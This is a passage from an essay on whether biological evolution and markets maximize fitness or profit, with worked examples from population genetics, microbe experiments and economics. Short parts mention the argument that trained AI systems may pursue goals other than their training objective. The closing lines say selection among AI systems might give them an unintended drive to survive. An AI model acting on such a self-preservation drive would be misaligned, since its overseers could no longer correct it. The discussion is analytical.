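Choosing fitness itself as the trait produces something that looks more like a goal. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, and if offspring always have the same fitness as their parents, the second term is zero. This leaves

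Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄.

If each type's fitness stays constant, selection raises mean fitness each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall. This is a simple version of what the geneticist R. A. Fisher called the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. Suppose two equally common types have fitness 1.0 and 1.2. The mean is 1.10 and the variance is 0.01, so the mean rises by 0.01/1.10, to about 1.109. After twenty generations, the fitter type makes up more than 97 percent of the population and the mean is about 1.195. The mean can't exceed 1.2, because the variance shrinks toward zero as the fitter type takes over.

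Fisher claimed that his theorem was a biological counterpart to the second law of thermodynamics. Sewall Wright, another founder of population genetics, connected the theorem with his picture of an *adaptive landscape*, in which height represents mean fitness and selection drives a population uphill to the nearest peak. Fisher strongly opposed this reading. As Birch points out, even if mean fitness never fell, it could stop rising before it reached a peak. Fisher also knew that mean fitness sometimes falls, because he constructed an example in 1941.

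### When the fitter type lowers the average

The simple version of the theorem assumes that a type's fitness stays the same however common the type becomes. Under frequency-dependent selection it doesn't, and the prisoner's dilemma is a good example. Suppose each individual meets one random partner and either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each and two defectors leave 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator leaves 5, and the cooperator leaves none. If *p* is the share of cooperators, then

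- a cooperator leaves 3p offspring on average,
- a defector leaves 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p,
- and the mean is p(3p) + (1 − p)(1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p².

When 90 percent of the population cooperates, cooperators average 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6, so the population mean is 2.89. Cooperators then make up 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or about 84 percent, of the next generation, and the mean falls to 2.82.

| Rounds of selection | Cooperators | Mean offspring |
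|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.50 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.84 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Defectors' fitness, 1 + 4p, is always higher than cooperators' fitness, 3p. Selection therefore favours defectors in every round, yet mean fitness falls toward 1, the lowest value it can have in this game.

The Price equation shows where the loss comes from. The variance in the first round is 0.325, so the covariance term adds 0.325/2.89, or 0.11, which would raise the mean to 3.00. But the next generation contains fewer cooperators, and everyone does better with a cooperator as a partner, so a cooperator's average drops to 2.52 and a defector's to 4.36. The second term subtracts 0.19 for these drops, and the mean ends at 2.82.

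In 1972, Price proposed that Fisher's theorem was about only the first of these amounts, the gain of 0.11. On his reading, it describes how mean fitness would change if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same. Read this way, the theorem is exactly true for almost any population. Some biologists, including Alan Grafen, attribute this partial change to natural selection and the rest of the change to a changing environment.

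Birch rejects this division because selection often causes the rest as well. He seems right about the prisoner's dilemma, where defectors left more offspring and this alone lowered everyone's prospects. Okasha has suggested restricting the claim to selection in a constant environment, where a gene's "environment" includes how common the other genes are. But selection can't act in such a population without changing how common genes are. Birch concludes that the restricted claim covers only cases where nobody doubted that mean fitness would rise.

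Something similar happens outside games. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (Sotala, 2023) takes an example from a biology textbook, in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks. The first trees shade the bushes around them and get more of the water and nutrients. Once every plant has a trunk, the trees shade one another, and each has put energy into wood instead of fruit. The average tree then leaves fewer offspring than the average bush did.

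### Shuffled genes and mutation

Mean fitness can also fall when each combination of genes has a constant fitness. Imagine a seaweed that carries one copy of each gene. One gene makes the stem long or short, and another makes it thick or thin. Long, thick stems and short, thin ones both give a fitness of 1, while the mismatched combinations give 0.6. At first, half the population has one good combination and half has the other, so the mean is 1. If they mate at random and the two genes are inherited independently, half the matings are between the two types, and half the offspring of those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the new generation therefore has a fitness of 0.6, and the mean drops to 0.9.

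Birch describes a 1964 model by Patrick Moran, with two genes, in which mean fitness decreases over time and the population settles far from any peak. Moran thought this refuted the whole idea of an adaptive landscape. According to Birch, it happens because selection depends on how well the current carriers of a gene are doing, whereas the fitness of their offspring also depends on the other genes they happen to receive. Wright's picture holds in some models with a single gene, if mating is random, fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is, and the types differ only in how well they survive.

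Mutation enters through the second term of the Price equation. Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so mutation lowers mean fitness while selection raises it. When mutation is frequent, the fittest type may lose to a less fit one, which biologists call the "survival of the flattest".

Harris works it out for a fitness peak shaped like a bell curve. If *f* is the fitness at the top, *d* the number of dimensions in which the organisms vary, and *ν* the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the square of the peak's width, the population's long-run growth factor is

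λ = f × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2).

Suppose organisms vary in one dimension. A narrow peak has a top fitness of 2.0, but a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide, so ν = 1 and λ is about 1.24. A broad peak has a top fitness of 1.5, but it is ten times as wide as a typical mutation, so ν = 0.01 and λ is about 1.43. The population on the lower peak outcompetes the one on the higher peak because most of its mutants have reasonably high fitness. According to Harris, experiments with viruses have confirmed the prediction.

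### Grafen's link between genes and optimizing agents

Grafen tried to defend a different kind of maximization. Biologists who study animal behaviour rely on what Okasha calls type 1 thinking, expecting an animal to act roughly as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. They seldom ask whether a population's mean fitness is rising. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't undermine this approach. When everyone defects, mean fitness is at its lowest, but each defector is still doing the best it can, because switching to cooperation would reduce its offspring from 1 to 0.

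In 2002, Grafen proved a set of links between the Price equation and the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. In that mathematics, an agent picks whichever of the available options gives the highest value of some maximand. Grafen used an organism's expected fitness relative to the population's average as the maximand, and the traits it could feasibly have as the options. In substance, he proved that:

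- if every organism has the best available trait, selection has no differences to act on, and no feasible variant would spread;
- if all organisms do equally badly, there are no differences to act on, but a better variant would spread if it appeared;
- if organisms differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with fitness;
- if there are no differences to act on and no feasible variant would spread, every organism has the best available trait.

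The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that all organisms face the same problem, and that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on what others do. Grafen extended the links to social behaviour in 2006 by replacing individual fitness with inclusive fitness, but he still assumed that selection was not frequency-dependent.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show where populations settle. His main example is the gene version behind sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy resist malaria without having the anaemia, people with two copies have the anaemia, and people with none lack the protection against malaria. If everyone started with one copy, everyone would have the best available trait, so by Grafen's definitions there would be nothing for selection to change. But random mating would give a quarter of the next generation no copies and another quarter two, so half of that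 generation would lack the best trait.

A population in which everyone had one sickle copy and one normal copy of the gene would have the most offspring, but it would not be stable, because about half the children would inherit a different combination. The population would instead settle on a mixture. If having no sickle copies reduces the number of offspring by 10 percent compared with having one, and having two reduces it by 80 percent, selection stops changing the gene frequencies when one copy in nine is the sickle version. This point is stable, even though only about 20 percent of people then have the best combination.

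Another difficulty is that Grafen's links describe single steps, which needn't add up to movement toward a fixed target. Sotala describes bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, each of which takes energy to produce. These bacteria kill off those that make neither. Once only immune bacteria are left, those that make the antidote but not the toxin grow faster and take over. When the toxin has gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither return. The toxin makers can then invade again, so the population can keep cycling even though a fitter type wins at each step.

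Birch sorts the possible meanings of "selection maximizes fitness" into four claims, each of which has exceptions.

| Claim | A case that doesn't fit |
|---|---|
| A population is stable exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum | A population made up entirely of defectors |
| Selection reliably raises mean fitness | The earlier rounds of the prisoner's dilemma |
| A population is stable exactly when every organism has the best available trait | The sickle-cell mixture |
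| Selection reliably moves a population toward having the best available trait | The cycle of toxin, antidote and neither |

One defence of the claims about individual organisms is that they hold in the long run. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last one. The sickle-cell mixture could be a temporary stop, because a mutation that gives full malaria resistance to everyone with one or two copies might someday arise and replace it. In Hammerstein's theory, each organism at the final stop is doing the best it can, given what the others do. But a population reaches that stop only if the environment stays the same for long enough and suitable mutations occur, and Birch points out that theory alone can't guarantee either.

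Birch leaves open the possibility that fitness is sometimes maximized. Many traits do seem close to the best available, and he suggests asking, for each one, which special conditions made that possible. This fits the examples above, where the outcome depended on the details of mating, mutation and competition, so knowing that selection was at work wasn't enough to predict a rise in fitness.

### Populations that evolve toward extinction

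A population dies out if its average falls so low that it can no longer replace itself. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, half of all offspring die before they can breed, whether they cooperate or defect. The population then grows only while the mean number of offspring is above 2. Starting from 1,000 individuals, 90 percent of them cooperators, it reaches nearly 3,800 after five generations. By then, fewer than 38 percent are cooperators and the mean has dropped below 2, so the population begins to shrink. By the eighth generation, almost all are defectors. The population then halves each generation and has died out by about the twentieth.

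Biologists call this *evolutionary suicide*. The deaths affect both types equally, so they don't change the ratio of the types' offspring. Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published a more realistic model in 1994, in which individuals with more of a competitive trait, such as large size, take resources from those with less. Competition within the species can push the trait to such extremes that the species dies out, even without other species involved. In their model this doesn't happen if the competitive advantage is small, or if the number of individuals the environment can support falls quickly as the trait increases. Selection can therefore lead to evolutionary suicide, but the model doesn't establish how common this is in nature.

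Experiments with microbes have come close to these models. Several used *Myxococcus xanthus*, the bacterium from Veit's example that forms spores when it starves. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes mutants that produce few spores alone but more than their share in a mixed group. Each time the group starves, these cheaters increase relative to the other cells, leaving fewer cells that can make enough spores for the next famine.

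Fiegna and Velicer (2003, *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*) mixed cheaters with normal bacteria and put them through several cycles of starvation, germination and growth. The outcomes varied with the cheater. Some cheaters persisted with little effect on the population, and others persisted after a severe crash. In some mixtures only the normal bacteria survived, and in others the whole population went extinct.

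The extinctions show that selection doesn't stop a type from spreading because it will later ruin the population. A planner that wanted descendants would have stopped the cheaters while normal cells were still plentiful. In the flask, the cheaters' advantage came before the harm, and that advantage determined which cells multiplied.

Cheaters don't always win, though. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which cooperators repeatedly exploited by cheaters evolved into a strain that could suppress them, probably by producing something that inhibits their growth. This apparent defense of the population doesn't require foresight either, because cells that suppress cheaters can benefit immediately by losing fewer spores to them.

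Selection among yeast cells can weaken a colony without making it noticeably smaller. Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment* reports that a yeast cell that breaks down sugar keeps only about 1 percent of the glucose it produces and releases the rest. Cheaters eat this glucose without helping to produce it, and soon outnumber the producers. To the experimenters' surprise, a mixed colony could be about as large as one without cheaters, but it was less likely to survive stress. A biologist who judged the colony's adaptation by its size would have missed this weakness, and selection among the cells did not correct it before the stress came.

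Selection among whole populations could favour those with fewer cheaters, much as Lewontin's mouse populations died out when the sterility gene became too common. But this kind of selection also acts only after some populations have failed, and it requires other populations to replace them, so it cannot work if there is only one.

### Twelve populations in identical flasks

Selection looks much more purposeful when the environment stays the same. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, he or a colleague moved one hundredth of each population into a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiplied about a hundredfold, over six to seven generations, before the next transfer. The researchers also froze samples at intervals so that they could later revive the ancestors and make them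 compete with their descendants.

All twelve populations improved, quickly at first and then more slowly. After 2,000 generations, the evolved bacteria grew about 37 percent faster than their ancestor, on average, when the two competed in the same flask. After 50,000 generations, the advantage was about 70 percent. The cells also became larger in all twelve. The populations changed in such similar ways that someone who had watched six of them could have predicted much of what would happen in the other six.

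This is good evidence that selection can have a repeatable direction, but the bacteria's fitness rose only relative to their ancestor. The average number of descendants a cell left in a day hardly changed, because throughout the experiment researchers discarded 99 percent of the population each day and the survivors multiplied about a hundredfold before the glucose ran out. The evolved bacteria were better at outcompeting their ancestors, but those ancestors were no longer in the flask. The result also depends on Lenski keeping conditions in the flasks the same for decades, and few natural environments stay that constant.

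The populations did not all evolve the same abilities. The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. A bacterium that could use it would have a large food supply to itself. Each population produced billions of mutations, but no such bacterium evolved for more than 30,000 generations. By generation 31,500, bacteria that ate citrate had appeared in one population, which then grew much larger, while the other eleven continued without the ability.

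In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations for the change. It might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that could have this effect only after certain earlier ones. To test these explanations, they revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If the mutation was just rare, bacteria from every period should have been equally likely to produce citrate eaters.

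Samples from later generations were significantly more likely to produce citrate-eating cells than samples from earlier ones. None appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations. Blount and colleagues concluded that some mutation by about generation 20,000 had made it possible for the ability to eat citrate to evolve later, without raising the general mutation rate.

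That earlier mutation can't have spread because it would one day make citrate usable. It must have been useful in some other way, been linked to something useful, or spread by luck. The experiment therefore supports both sides of the argument about direction. A constant environment pushed all twelve populations toward faster growth on glucose. Citrate was also present in all of them, and using it would have been a great advantage, but that didn't direct selection toward it. Whether a population evolved the ability to use citrate depended on accidents of its history.

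### Fitness as a measure of selection

Sotala argues that selection acts on particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours them. He therefore rejects the assumption, made in the examples so far, that fitness is selection's target.

He imagines breeding peppered moths to be lighter. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene version for light wings, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder selects by appearance and breeds all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. The share of the light version rises from 60 percent to 67.5 percent. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, each original copy of the light version leaves an average of 45 copies, and each copy of the dark version leaves 32.5.

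The breeder was optimizing for light wings, and these numbers, the fitnesses of the two versions, record how much she favoured them. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that she was optimizing for fitness. If she had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds eat the moths they can see most easily. In industrial England, soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths became common. When the air got cleaner, light moths became common. Sotala concludes that the targets were different at different times, and that calling them all "fitness" hides this.

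In the philosophy of biology, *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) similarly argues that fitness, under each of four definitions, measures the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can be stated without the word "fitness".

Sotala criticizes a version of Hubinger and colleagues' comparison, in which contraception is a sign that an AI system may end up pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained for. He replies that selection favoured several desires, including to have sex, to have children and to protect them, and that most people still have these desires. He adds that humans limited family size long before modern contraception. He suggests that if trainers kept rewarding one thing, an AI system might stay closer to it than humans have to fitness. But he treats this as weak evidence and warns against relying on the analogy.

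The best answer is a reader's comment on the post. The commenter, leogao, agrees that fitness is "somewhat sloppy shorthand" for an objective, and that calling it the breeder's aim would be strange. But he thinks wild moths are different. A breeder can choose a colour at random and then arrange for moths of that colour to survive. In nature the causation is reversed, because the surroundings determine which moths survive, and that determines the colour. Light and dark wings are then two means of surviving and reproducing, so survival and reproduction describe the target better than a changing list of colours.

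This answer supports predictions. Someone who thought in terms of survival would have expected light moths to return when the air got cleaner, as long as some were left, while someone who thought selection had been aiming at dark wings would have been surprised. Sotala's account can accommodate the change afterwards, but nobody can predict the next target from a list of past ones.

In later comments, Sotala accepts that a trait can persist after it has stopped having the effects for which selection favoured it. He disputes the stronger claim that humans have abandoned a single goal that evolution set them. Leogao replies that the weaker claim is enough to support the warning about AI. If so, the warning doesn't depend on whether evolution had fitness as a target.

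Treating survival and reproduction as the target also leaves open how to count success. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* holds that evolution has a utility function, the number of copies of the relevant genes, and that humans have done extremely well by it. But the *Myxococcus* cheaters increased their share of a population that was heading for extinction, so they succeeded by relative frequency even though the number of copies collapsed. Selection in the flask followed relative frequency. An account of what evolution selects for may also change with the weight each organism gets, since bacteria and trees arguably make up more of life than humans do, as a commenter on *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* observes.

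The standard of leaving more copies than one's current rivals does apply in every generation, but it doesn't describe a particular state of a population, as a target in Flint's sense must. The defectors met it in every round as the mean fell toward 1, and the bacteria in the toxin cycle kept meeting it and ended up back where they had started.

Another commenter, in the discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, tries to turn the standard into a fixed trait. Animals in a cold place evolve long fur, and if they move somewhere warm they evolve short fur. One could say that selection favoured the same strategy throughout, "long fur if it is cold, short fur otherwise", and some animals do change their coats this way. In principle, one could extend the strategy to cover every possible environment, and selection would always favour it. But no organism has such a strategy,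 the commenter explains, because genes and brains that prepare an animal for conditions it never meets take resources to maintain and are easily damaged by mutation. A species that lives in the cold for long enough will therefore lose its adaptations to heat.

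## Whether markets select, and what they could be said to maximize

Economists have had a similar argument about firms, with profit in the place of fitness. The textbook assumption is that firms maximize profit, although few managers know enough to do so. A common defence of this assumption is that competition removes the firms that fail to maximize profit. If that is right, economists can predict an industry's behaviour from the goal of maximum profit even if nobody in the industry has that goal.

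### Alchian's survivors

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argued that "maximize profit" is poor advice when the future is uncertain. If one investment has a higher average return and another carries less risk of a large loss, neither is simply "the maximum". Alchian proposed asking instead which firms survive. To survive, a firm needs only positive profits, not the largest possible ones, and it can earn them by calculation or by luck.

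Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving the next day, although no traveller chose the road for its petrol. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, because the cars stranded on that road can start again.

He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose every employer truthfully tells a survey that higher wages don't affect how many people he hires. One firm makes a batch of goods with ten hours of labour and £50 worth of machinery, and another uses five hours and £110 worth. At £10 an hour, their costs are £150 and £160. At £15 an hour, they are £200 and £185, so if a batch sells for £190, only the second firm can stay in business. The industry will end up using less labour for each machine, as the textbooks predict,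 even though no firm has changed its methods.

Long survival doesn't prove skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and someone who saw only those pairs might think the leaders were skilled at tossing coins.

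Alchian suggested that imitation plays the part of heredity in an economy, innovation the part of mutation, and positive profits the part of natural selection, though he did not deny that business people plan. Firms copy the pricing rules and accounting ratios of successful competitors, and a careless copy sometimes works better than the original. But he didn't expect this to lead to the best possible methods. A firm that makes only immediate improvements can get stuck, like a nearsighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock when it would have to go down first to reach the top of the heap. A firm also only has to do better than its actual competitors, so it can succeed with poor methods if theirs are worse.

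### What Friedman's argument requires

Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay on economic method. He allowed that the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour might be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but argued that firms that happened to behave as well-informed maximizers would prosper and expand, while the others would lose resources. He concluded that natural selection helps to justify assuming that firms maximize their returns. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal's special issue, calls Alchian's claim much milder, since Alchian expected only that survivors would be better than their rivals.

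Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his doctoral dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple models of an industry under selection. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that Friedman's conclusion turned out to depend on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

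One condition for market selection is that firms keep behaving in the way that made them grow. Behavior determined by what Friedman called "random chance" fails this condition. A firm that sets its output by rolling a die may hit on the most profitable quantity this year and expand, but next year it will roll again, so the result is a larger firm that still chooses at random. Selection needs something more durable, such as a *routine*, which is a regular way of doing things like setting prices or reordering stock. Researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology found in the 1950s and 1960s that large firms made most everyday decisions by following standard procedures rather than working out the best option each time. These findings counted against the textbook picture of managers, but they also showed that firms had habits on which selection could act.

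Selection also needs time. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models by Glenn Carroll and J. Richard Harrison in which competition between organizations took a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often lasted if they became established early. In a model by Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens, luck tends to persist from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. The best performers are then increasingly likely to be lucky rather than skilled, so selection can work against the most skilled firms.

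The environment must also stay stable, and firms can change it by growing. When firms that use one technology expand, they bid up the price of their materials and push down the price of what they sell, which may make another technology more profitable. Winter and his collaborator Richard Nelson pointed out that the ranking of business methods by profit may therefore change with market conditions. Profit in such a market is frequency-dependent, as the number of offspring was in the prisoner's dilemma.

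### Whether firms inherit anything

Even stable routines may be copied too poorly for selection to build anything complicated from them. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky compares companies with DNA, which is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. A gene that gives a 3 percent advantage can last long enough to spread through a population over 768 generations, and genes that depend on it can then spread too. But much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied. If each spin-off keeps half of what was distinctive about its parent, only about 6 percent is left after four generations. Companies have also had few generations in which to evolve, at most ten by Yudkowsky's estimate.

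Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent companies go bankrupt and that the survivors are more competent as a result. But he points out that short-lived stars disappear too, and nobody expects to find stars with complex internal parts that make them burn longer, because a star that lasts doesn't pass on its longevity. Bankruptcies that remove the worse half of an industry contribute one bit of optimization by his measure. A company's complex features may take hundreds of bits to specify, and he concludes that human designers supply nearly all of those bits.

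One reader replied that companies copy one another's successful ideas without needing offspring, which was Alchian's point about imitation. Another answered that such copying is often slow. W. Edwards Deming and others urged American manufacturers to adopt statistical quality control from the 1930s to the 1980s, but few did. Company growth may be a better answer to Yudkowsky. A restaurant chain that opens 500 branches from the same manual copies its routines quite accurately 500 times without founding a new company. But people wrote the manual and can rewrite it as soon as they expect it to fail.

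Another commenter on the essay points out that selection can have important effects without meeting Yudkowsky's conditions, which are needed to build complex structures. One round of selection may be enough if the variant already exists. Suppose a few banks lend recklessly during a long boom and grow faster than the rest. They could come to dominate lending even though no bank had evolved anything new. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that selection can create complex structures among firms than to doubt that it can change a market.

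### How closely growth follows productivity

The strength of selection depends on how much faster the better firms grow. In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2009) studied large samples of Italian and French industrial firms. The more efficient firms were persistently more profitable, but growth was much more weakly related to productivity or profitability, if at all. They concluded that selection is much weaker than economists usually assume, and that firms have wide freedom in how they respond to being efficient. For example, the owners of an efficient firm may take the profits as income rather than build another factory.

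A weak relation between productivity and growth can still matter if it lasts. Suppose, generously, that their correlation is 0.2, so that productivity accounts for 4 percent of the variation in growth, and that annual growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Compare a firm one standard deviation above average in productivity with a firm one standard deviation below. The better firm will grow 8 points faster on average, but it will outgrow the other in only about 61 percent of years. If its advantage lasts for twenty years and luck is independent from year to year, the probability that it will have grown more over the whole period is about 90 percent, but the weaker firm may copy it in that time.

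An industry can also become more productive without selection. If two firms of equal size produce 10 and 20 units per worker, the average is 15. That average rises to 16 if the better firm's share of the workers grows to 60 percent, or if each firm learns to produce one more unit per worker. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, separated these two contributions for manufacturing in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that improvement within firms contributed more.

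Newer research suggests that selection is real but may be weakening. Ryan Decker and colleagues reported in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that the growth of American businesses still responds to their productivity, but less than in earlier decades.

### Traders who bet on a coin

Selection should be stronger in financial markets, where wealth can change hands every day. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have shown that, under certain conditions, such markets shift wealth toward people with accurate beliefs.

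Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Before each toss, traders can buy tickets that pay £1 if it lands heads and others that pay £1 if it lands tails. Alice correctly believes that the chance of heads is 60 percent, while Bob thinks it is 50. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them, so they divide their money between the tickets in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. Alice spends 60 percent of her wealth on heads, and Bob spends 50 percent of his.

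They pay the same price for a ticket, so it cancels out when we compare them. If the coin lands heads, the ratio of Alice's wealth to Bob's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If it lands tails, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per toss. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so if they start with equal wealth, it typically takes Alice some 230 tosses to become 100 times richer than Bob. The market is following Bayes' rule, with wealth in the place of probability, and it favours Alice just as an observer would come to favour the hypothesis that the coin is biased.

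Luck can delay this, and after 230 tosses Bob will still be richer about 6 percent of the time. The time also depends on how often they bet. With one toss each trading day, 230 tosses take about a year. But if each bet were a decision to build a factory, made every five years, 230 bets would take more than a thousand years.

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley proved that the result doesn't depend on logarithmic utility if the economy's resources stay within fixed bounds, the traders are equally patient, and they can trade on every possible event. It can fail if some traders are less patient. Suppose Alice spends 3 percent of her wealth on living expenses between tosses and Bob spends 0.5 percent. The difference in spending lowers the logarithm of the ratio of Alice's wealth to Bob's by about 0.025 each time, more than the 0.020 she gains from her better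 beliefs, so Bob eventually owns nearly everything. The result can also fail if the market is *incomplete*, meaning that traders can't bet on or insure against some events.

### Profitable firms in an inefficient economy

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) tests whether Friedman's argument holds for firms. In its main model, a firm can pay for production only out of its past earnings. Under reasonable conditions, the firms that maximize profit drive out the others, as Friedman expected.

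The economy may still not reach the outcome that textbooks predict. As firms grow, they produce more, which changes prices and therefore which firms are most profitable. If prices respond strongly enough to output, the economy can cycle or fluctuate chaotically forever. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, it produces less than it could with the same resources. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had warned that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, economists should put selection itself into their models.

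Blume and Easley then let investors put money into any firm. If all investors forecast correctly, none of them will fund a firm that doesn't maximize profit, so no such firm opens and selection has nothing to remove. If investors disagree, the market in this model is incomplete, and those with mistaken beliefs may become richer and keep funding badly run firms. Selection through investors therefore supports Friedman's conclusion even less than selection through past earnings does.

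### What a market's maximand could be

A market as a whole does not maximize profit. Under the assumptions of Blume and Easley's model, every firm earns zero profit in a competitive equilibrium, because competition removes any surplus over costs. The same firms could usually earn more by merging into a monopoly. Selection for profit can therefore lower total profit, much as selection for defectors lowered the average number of offspring.

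A better candidate for what markets maximize is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive equilibrium maximizes such a sum. Each person's weight depends on how much an extra pound would be worth to them in that equilibrium, and therefore on what they own.

Suppose Ann and Ben each get utility 2 ln(loaves) + ln(bottles) from bread and wine, and one of them owns twelve loaves while the other owns twelve bottles. In equilibrium, a loaf costs twice as much as a bottle, so the one who owns the bread is twice as rich.

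| Ownership at the start | Ann consumes | Ben consumes | Weights, Ann to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has the bread, Ben the wine | 8 loaves, 8 bottles | 4 loaves, 4 bottles | 2 to 1 |
| Ann has the wine, Ben the bread | 4 loaves, 4 bottles | 8 loaves, 8 bottles | 1 to 2 |

The people, tastes and goods are the same in both rows, but the market maximizes a different sum in each. If Ann starts with the bread and a tax transfers three of her loaves to Ben, the weights become equal. An agent whose goal was to give Ann's welfare double weight would try to prevent the tax, whereas the market would reach another equilibrium. In the coin market, recalculating the weights after each toss would show them shifting toward Alice as she got richer.

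Negishi's sum is useful because economists can find an equilibrium by maximizing it, provided they find the right weights. It therefore meets Dennett's standard for a real pattern better than talk of what the market "wants" usually does. But Negishi's result assumes that nobody has the power to set prices, that no markets are missing, and that people don't affect one another in ways prices don't reflect, such as through pollution. The sum also doesn't support Land's view that capital seeks only to grow, because growth counts toward the sum only as far as people value what it brings them.

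Friedrich Hayek argued that a market serves its participants' many different ends without ranking them on a single scale of values or having ends of its own. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he contrasted it with a household or a firm, which directs its resources toward one set of ends. He used *catallaxy* for the order that arises when many households and firms trade with one another. A baker can sell bread to a church and to a casino without sharing the aims of either, and both can buy it without agreeing on whose aims matter more.

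Negishi's result is compatible with Hayek's description, because every utility in the sum belongs to a person and none to the market. But the weights also show that the market serves the ends of the rich more fully than those of the poor, which is easy to miss in Hayek's description. People who say that the market "wants" luxury flats rather than cheap ones are often describing the weights, and it would be more exact to say that the buyers of luxury flats have more to spend.

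### Traders who bid at random

An efficient result can look like the work of selection or intelligence when it involves neither. In their 1993 paper *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the human traders in a double auction with computer programs that named prices at random. In a double auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid and an asking price meet. The programs had no memory and learned nothing, and none was removed for trading badly.

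Gode and Sunder added one restriction, that no buyer could pay more than the goods were worth to it and no seller could accept less than its costs. With this rule, the programs achieved close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade.

To see why, suppose two buyers value an item at £10 and £6, and two sellers can supply one for £2 and £8. The largest possible gain is £8, if the £10 buyer deals with the £2 seller and nobody else trades. The restriction rules out a sale by the £8 seller to the £6 buyer, the only pairing that would lose money. If each buyer bids a random amount up to its own value, the £10 buyer bids higher 70 percent of the time, so it will tend to trade first. Even if the £10 buyer deals with the £8 seller and the £6 buyer with the £2 seller, the total gain is £6, three-quarters of the maximum.

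The restriction resembles Alchian's requirement of positive profits, but it prevents the programs from making losing trades, whereas Alchian's firms disappear after they lose money. The auction's rules produced the efficiency, so an efficient allocation alone is not evidence of selection or of clever traders.

However, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that prices in such random markets approach the equilibrium price only under particular conditions of supply and demand. They argued that, in general, traders need at least a little intelligence for prices to reach equilibrium. Gode and Sunder also fixed every value and cost in advance. While random bids can distribute existing goods well, they can't lead anyone to invent a cheaper way of making them.

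People in real markets plan, so a market isn't wholly blind. Selection still occurs among firms with lasting routines, but it acts on the differences that remain after people have tried to anticipate it.

The members' plans need not add up to a plan for the whole market. The owners of a fishing fleet may all see that the fish are running out and still catch as many as they can, because any fish that one boat leaves behind will probably be caught by another. Unlike the *Myxococcus* cheaters, the owners can agree on quotas before the fish stock collapses, if they can find someone to enforce them.

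## Whether selection among AI systems would give them drives of their own

Yudkowsky doubted that selection could build anything complicated out of firms, because firms copy one another poorly. But a developer can copy a trained AI model exactly, or change one part of it and keep the rest. Some researchers therefore expect selection to shape AI systems as it shaped animals, and to give them a drive to survive that no developer intended.

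### From copying to selfishness

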